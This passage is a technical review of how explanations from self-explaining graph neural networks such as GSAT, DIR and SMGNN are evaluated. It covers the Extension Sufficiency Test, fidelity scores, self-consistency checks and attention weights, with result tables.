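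This is consistent with GSAT's theorem, which applies only if each label goes with exactly one pattern, whereas here many mixtures of red and blue nodes share a label. If the classes are equally common, the choice between green and violet shares 1 bit with the label and 1 bit with the graph, so it scores 1 − β on the information bottleneck objective. Highlighting all the red and blue nodes also shares 1 bit with the label but might share 20 bits with the graph. It would then score 1 − 20β, which is lower than the irrelevant explanation's score.

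The theorem describes a simpler version of GSAT than the one people train. In the proof, the classifier reads the keep-probabilities directly, but in training it receives random draws. If the draws were exactly 0 or 1, the unselected node would also be present in 70% of them, and the classifier could not tell which node had been selected. GSAT's actual draws lie between 0 and 1, and a keep-probability of 1 always gives a gate of 1, so the classifier could still distinguish the nodes. SMGNN doesn't have this difficulty because its default is 0, which removes the unselected node.

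The selector must also be able to encode the label in an irrelevant node's gate. The green and violet nodes have no edges, so under ordinary message passing they would get the same gates in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues used a network that adds a sum over all nodes to each node's update, so an isolated node's vector can depend on the red and blue counts. Without such a sum, a node's gate can depend only on the part of the graph within a few edges of that node.

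### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The older scores are unreliable at rejecting the green and violet explanations. In a graph with a red majority, the explanation is the green node. When everything else is removed, red and blue tie at zero, which the selector treats as negative, so the prediction holds and the green node passes Fid₋. It also passes RFid₋, because deleting edges leaves the counts unchanged. Necessity scores rate the node as necessary, because the classifier depends on it as a signal and removing it disturbs the output. In a graph with a blue majority, the violet node fails Fid₋ because the tie now reverses the prediction, but it still passes RFid₋.

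Azzolin and colleagues proposed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation R and removes nodes and edges from the rest of the graph G together:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here f is the complete model, including its selector, and d measures the difference between two predictions. The test must rerun the selector, because the classifier alone would give the same answer for the same highlighted node no matter how much of the graph was deleted. With the selector included, deleting enough red nodes leaves a blue majority, which changes the prediction even though the green node remains.

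EST uses the largest change, not the average that most scores use, so many harmless removals cannot hide a damaging one. Passing a complete search would guarantee that no removal outside the explanation could change the prediction. A complete search is impossible for most graphs, so the test draws 50 subgraphs. Each draw keeps the explanation, about half of the other nodes, and about half of the remaining edges. The test rejects the explanation if any draw changes the predicted class or, with two classes, leaves the model close to undecided.

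Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately prepared models that highlight irrelevant nodes, to compare the scores on explanations that are certainly wrong. They then checked explanations that contain everything relevant, which a sufficiency score should accept. The table gives the percentage of GSAT explanations that each score rejected. "Digits" is MNIST as graphs of image patches, and "sentiment" is short texts as graphs of words. Counterfactual fidelity (CF) changes the gates but not the graph.

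| Score | Wrong, red–blue | Wrong, MUTAG | Wrong, digits | Wrong, sentiment | Complete, red–blue | Complete, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid₋ | 12 | 21 | 65 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| RFid₋ | 11 | 70 | 99 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Suf | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
| CF | 50 | 68 | 95 | 37 | 13 | 7 |
| EST | 49 | 94 | 100 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

EST did best overall, rejecting at least about half of the wrong explanations on every dataset and few of the complete ones. Suf scored very well on MUTAG and the digits, but the last two columns show that it readily rejects any explanation. On the red–blue graphs, CF matched EST for GSAT, but for SMGNN it rejected only 5% of the wrong explanations, compared with 48% for EST.

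Even so, EST missed about half of the wrong explanations on the red–blue graphs, where every wrong explanation is a green or violet node, probably because its draws are random. In a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, keeping each node with probability one half removes the blue majority about 3% of the time, so at least one of 50 draws would change the prediction in roughly three quarters of such graphs. With 80 blue and 20 red nodes, this would almost never happen. More draws raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%. A search that deliberately removed the nodes most likely to change the prediction should do much better.

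### What ordinary training produces

A theorem about what a model could do doesn't show what training will produce, so Azzolin and colleagues trained the three models with their usual losses and applied the tests to the explanations. The figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the share of explanations that each test rejected.

| Data and model | Accuracy | EST | Fid₋ | RFid₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
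| Red–blue, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Red–blue, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Red–blue, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Sentiment, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
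| Sentiment, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

A test can reject an explanation that is relevant to the decision but incomplete. In the GSAT run on red–blue graphs that Azzolin and colleagues describe in detail, the model usually highlighted one red node for a red majority and one blue node for a blue majority. These explanations have the right colour but leave out nearly all the nodes that the model had to count. Fid₋ rejected only 0.9% of the explanations in this run, since a single blue node is still a blue majority, while EST rejected 58.7%.

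The results for SMGNN and DIR were closer to what the theorem describes. In one run, SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes for graphs with a red majority and nothing for the others. Fid₋ accepted all the green-and-violet explanations, but EST rejected 99% of them. DIR highlighted the violet node for one class and roughly one blue node for the other. On the digit data, an SMGNN run highlighted background patches, and on the sentiment data, a DIR run highlighted commas, full stops and common function words.

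The researchers chose settings for DIR and SMGNN that made this failure more likely. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and they cut that share from 50% to 1% on the red–blue graphs and from 60% to 10% on the sentiment data. They also tuned SMGNN to give sparser explanations on three of the four datasets. GSAT kept its normal settings, so its results are a better guide to what users would see. DIR's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points under the tighter settings, so accuracy did not reveal that its explanations had become unrelated to its decisions.

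GSAT's two low rejection rates have different causes. On the digits, its explanations covered the digit and some background, and its gates ranked the correct patches well, with an AUROC of 0.825. On the sentiment data, all its gates were close to 1, so the explanation was the whole graph. It passed every sufficiency test automatically because there was nothing left to remove.

The MUTAG results are the hardest to interpret. GSAT often highlighted carbon and nitrogen atoms, which are not informative on their own, though nitrogen is also part of the accepted nitro and amino groups. Azzolin and colleagues say they cannot judge these explanations by eye. GSAT's earlier near-perfect AUROC on MUTAG does not necessarily conflict with a 64.5% rejection rate, because AUROC measures how well the gates rank the accepted groups, while EST tests whether the nodes above a cut-off determine the prediction.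 The two studies also used different networks.

### What EST cannot settle

EST has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as other removal tests. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some good explanations than let a misleading one through. That policy is reasonable for an auditor, but it makes the MUTAG figure an upper estimate of how often the explanations omit something the model used. They checked complete explanations only on the red–blue graphs and the digits, so the rate of false alarms on molecules is unknown. The red–blue result is easier to trust, since removing nodes from one of those graphs leaves a graph that still has a well-defined majority.

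EST does not penalize redundant nodes in an explanation. Adding nodes leaves less to remove, so it can only make the test easier to pass, and the entire graph always passes. The rejection rate therefore depends on the cut-off used to turn gates into an explanation. For GSAT, the researchers used 0.9 on three datasets and 0.5 on the red–blue graphs. A lower cut-off would highlight more nodes and probably give fewer rejections for the same trained model. EST needs to be paired with a measure of explanation size, or with a necessity score such as Nec that falls when an explanation includes unnecessary nodes.

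EST's formula includes the older tests, but its practical version does not. With dozens of nodes outside the explanation, 50 random draws will almost never produce the explanation on its own, the only case Fid₋ checks. RFid₋ deletes 90% of outside edges and keeps all the nodes, so it also tests graphs that EST rarely draws. On the digits, RFid₋ rejected 5.3% of GSAT's explanations, compared with 2.4% for EST. Testing the explanation on its own would take one extra run.

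EST also only removes parts of the graph. Suppose a graph has five blue nodes and three red ones, and an explanation highlights all five blue nodes. Removing red nodes cannot change the majority, so the explanation passes, and Azzolin and colleagues count such explanations as complete. But the prediction also depended on there being no more than four red nodes. Replacing the unhighlighted part of the graph with the unhighlighted part of a graph that has 40 red nodes reverses the prediction. Some of Suf's apparent false alarms on the red–blue data may be correct for this reason. Whether EST or Suf is right depends on whether the explanation should cover what was absent from the graph as well as what was present.

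### Running a model on its own explanation

Tai and colleagues use a second pass to correct edge scores, and this pass can also test an explanation without random removals or a known answer. If the model selects different edges when given its own explanation as input, the explanation is self-inconsistent. This test is related to sufficiency, because a subgraph that contains the evidence for a decision should make the model select the same evidence again.

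The red–blue example shows that the link is weak. If the selector receives only the green node, it finds a tie and chooses green again, so this irrelevant explanation is self-consistent. If it receives only the violet node, it also finds a tie, but the rule then selects the green node, which is no longer present. The check would therefore expose the violet explanation and pass the green one, as Fid₋ does.

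A model can also become self-consistent by keeping the whole graph as its explanation. Tai and colleagues report that when an earlier method trained models directly for self-consistency, one model's average gate on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, rose from 89% to 99.99%, so its explanation was effectively the whole graph. Its Fid₋ error, the share of predictions that change when the model sees only its explanation, fell to zero, but agreement with the accepted chemical groups got worse, with AUROC dropping from 0.917 to 0.818. Adding a penalty on explanation size lowered the average gate to about 10% and raised the AUROC to 0.983, but the Fid₋ error was 0.61%, so ranking by Fid₋ alone would favor the uninformative whole-graph explanation.

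Tai and colleagues' own correction had mixed results for a similar reason. It improved AUROC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiment, by up to 3.9 percentage points, but Fid₋ sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They attribute the mixed Fid₋ results to unfamiliar inputs and to Fid₋ favoring padded explanations, and they rely mainly on AUROC. Both objections are sound, but it remains unclear whether the corrected scores describe the models more faithfully.

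The model called GAT in these experiments is an edge gate without a size penalty. It computes each edge score with a small network and a sigmoid function, then multiplies the edge's messages by that score in a GIN. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the softmax weights of an actual GAT.

### Other work on evaluation from 2026

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem even when the explanation is correct. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) identify one cause. Explainers usually test an edge by multiplying its message vector by a number between 0 and 1, which removes information but also makes the vector shorter. They used the known explanations as masks to rule out poor explanations as the cause, and found that messages were still much shorter than in the original graph and that the gap grew from layer to layer.

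Suppose an edge carries 20% of the total squared length of all messages in one layer, and the mask multiplies its message by 0.5. The squared length of that message falls to a quarter, so the total falls to 85%. If the same happened in each of three layers, the product of the three ratios would be about 61%. The prediction might then change because the network's signals have become weaker, regardless of what information the edge carried.

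Their alternative keeps the expected squared length constant by mixing the message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

new message = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The message is unchanged at ρ = 1 and keeps only its length at ρ = 0. An explainer built on this idea improved average AUROC by 7.57% over the best alternative across eight datasets. Keeping the length avoids one kind of unfamiliar input but may introduce another, because the network was not trained on messages that point in random directions either. In an attention network, setting a message to zero also shrinks the total signal, but deleting the edge may not, because the other attention weights rise.

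In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) evaluate an explanation by how much it helps a new GNN generalize. They train the GNN with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty. An explanation that identifies the real cause of a label should improve performance, because the cause still determines the label when the rest of the graph changes.

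They trained 11,200 models, covering eight explainers and four kinds of GNN. When they used the known explanations to guide GAT models, the score was positive in all 32 cases in their main comparison, ranging from 0.01% to 10.6%. These scores are probably too high, because for each training set they report the best result from three shifted test sets. Even if guidance had no effect, the best of three would be positive seven times out of eight, assuming symmetrical and independent noise. Several explainers scored exactly zero on a dataset of triangles because the procedure reduces each explainer's output to one typical subgraph, often a three-node path that matches almost everything in the graph.

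Even a flawless version of this score would measure something other than faithfulness. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight the shortcut. A new GNN trained to follow that explanation will do badly on shifted data, so the explanation will get a low score because it describes the model accurately. The score is useful to a chemist who wants to know what makes molecules toxic, but much less useful to someone checking what a particular network did.

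### Gates, attention weights and variances

The theorem and the experiments with EST concern gates on nodes and edges in models that have a selector and a classifier. They do not show that the attention weights of a GAT are irrelevant to its predictions. A standard GAT has no separate selector, and its training loss does not penalise attention to many neighbours. Training therefore does not put comparable pressure on it to concentrate its evidence in one node, and the evidence can reach the prediction along any edge with a positive weight.

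The underlying mechanism could still operate, because from the second layer on, a GAT computes its weights from vectors that already contain information about other nodes. Suppose node i has two neighbours whose messages are always 1 and −1. A GATv2 head could put most of the weight on the first neighbour when i has many red nodes around it, and on the second when it has few. The weighted sum would pass this information to later layers, and a picture of the weights would show a thick line to a neighbour unrelated to the red nodes. A GAT head cannot change which neighbour gets more weight, but it can change how much more, which also carries information. None of these studies tested whether trained attention networks do this.

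EST would be a practical test of whether highly attended edges are sufficient. One could keep the edges ranked highest by averaged attention or by GATT, remove random parts of the rest of the graph and rerun the GAT. For a node classifier, only the part of the graph within reach of the target node matters. The test would have the same limits as it does for gates, and researchers would have to report how many edges they kept, since a large enough set always passes.

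An explanation can have low variance and still be irrelevant to the decision. In the optimal GSAT model for the red–blue graphs, the highlighted green or violet node has a keep-probability of 1, so the variance of its gate, p(1 − p), is zero. The unselected nodes, including all the red and blue ones that decided the label, have the default keep-probability of 0.7, which gives a standard deviation of 0.46. Anyone who treated low variance as a sign of importance would therefore choose the irrelevant node. These experiments did not examine attention variances in VGAT and similar models, which arise differently.
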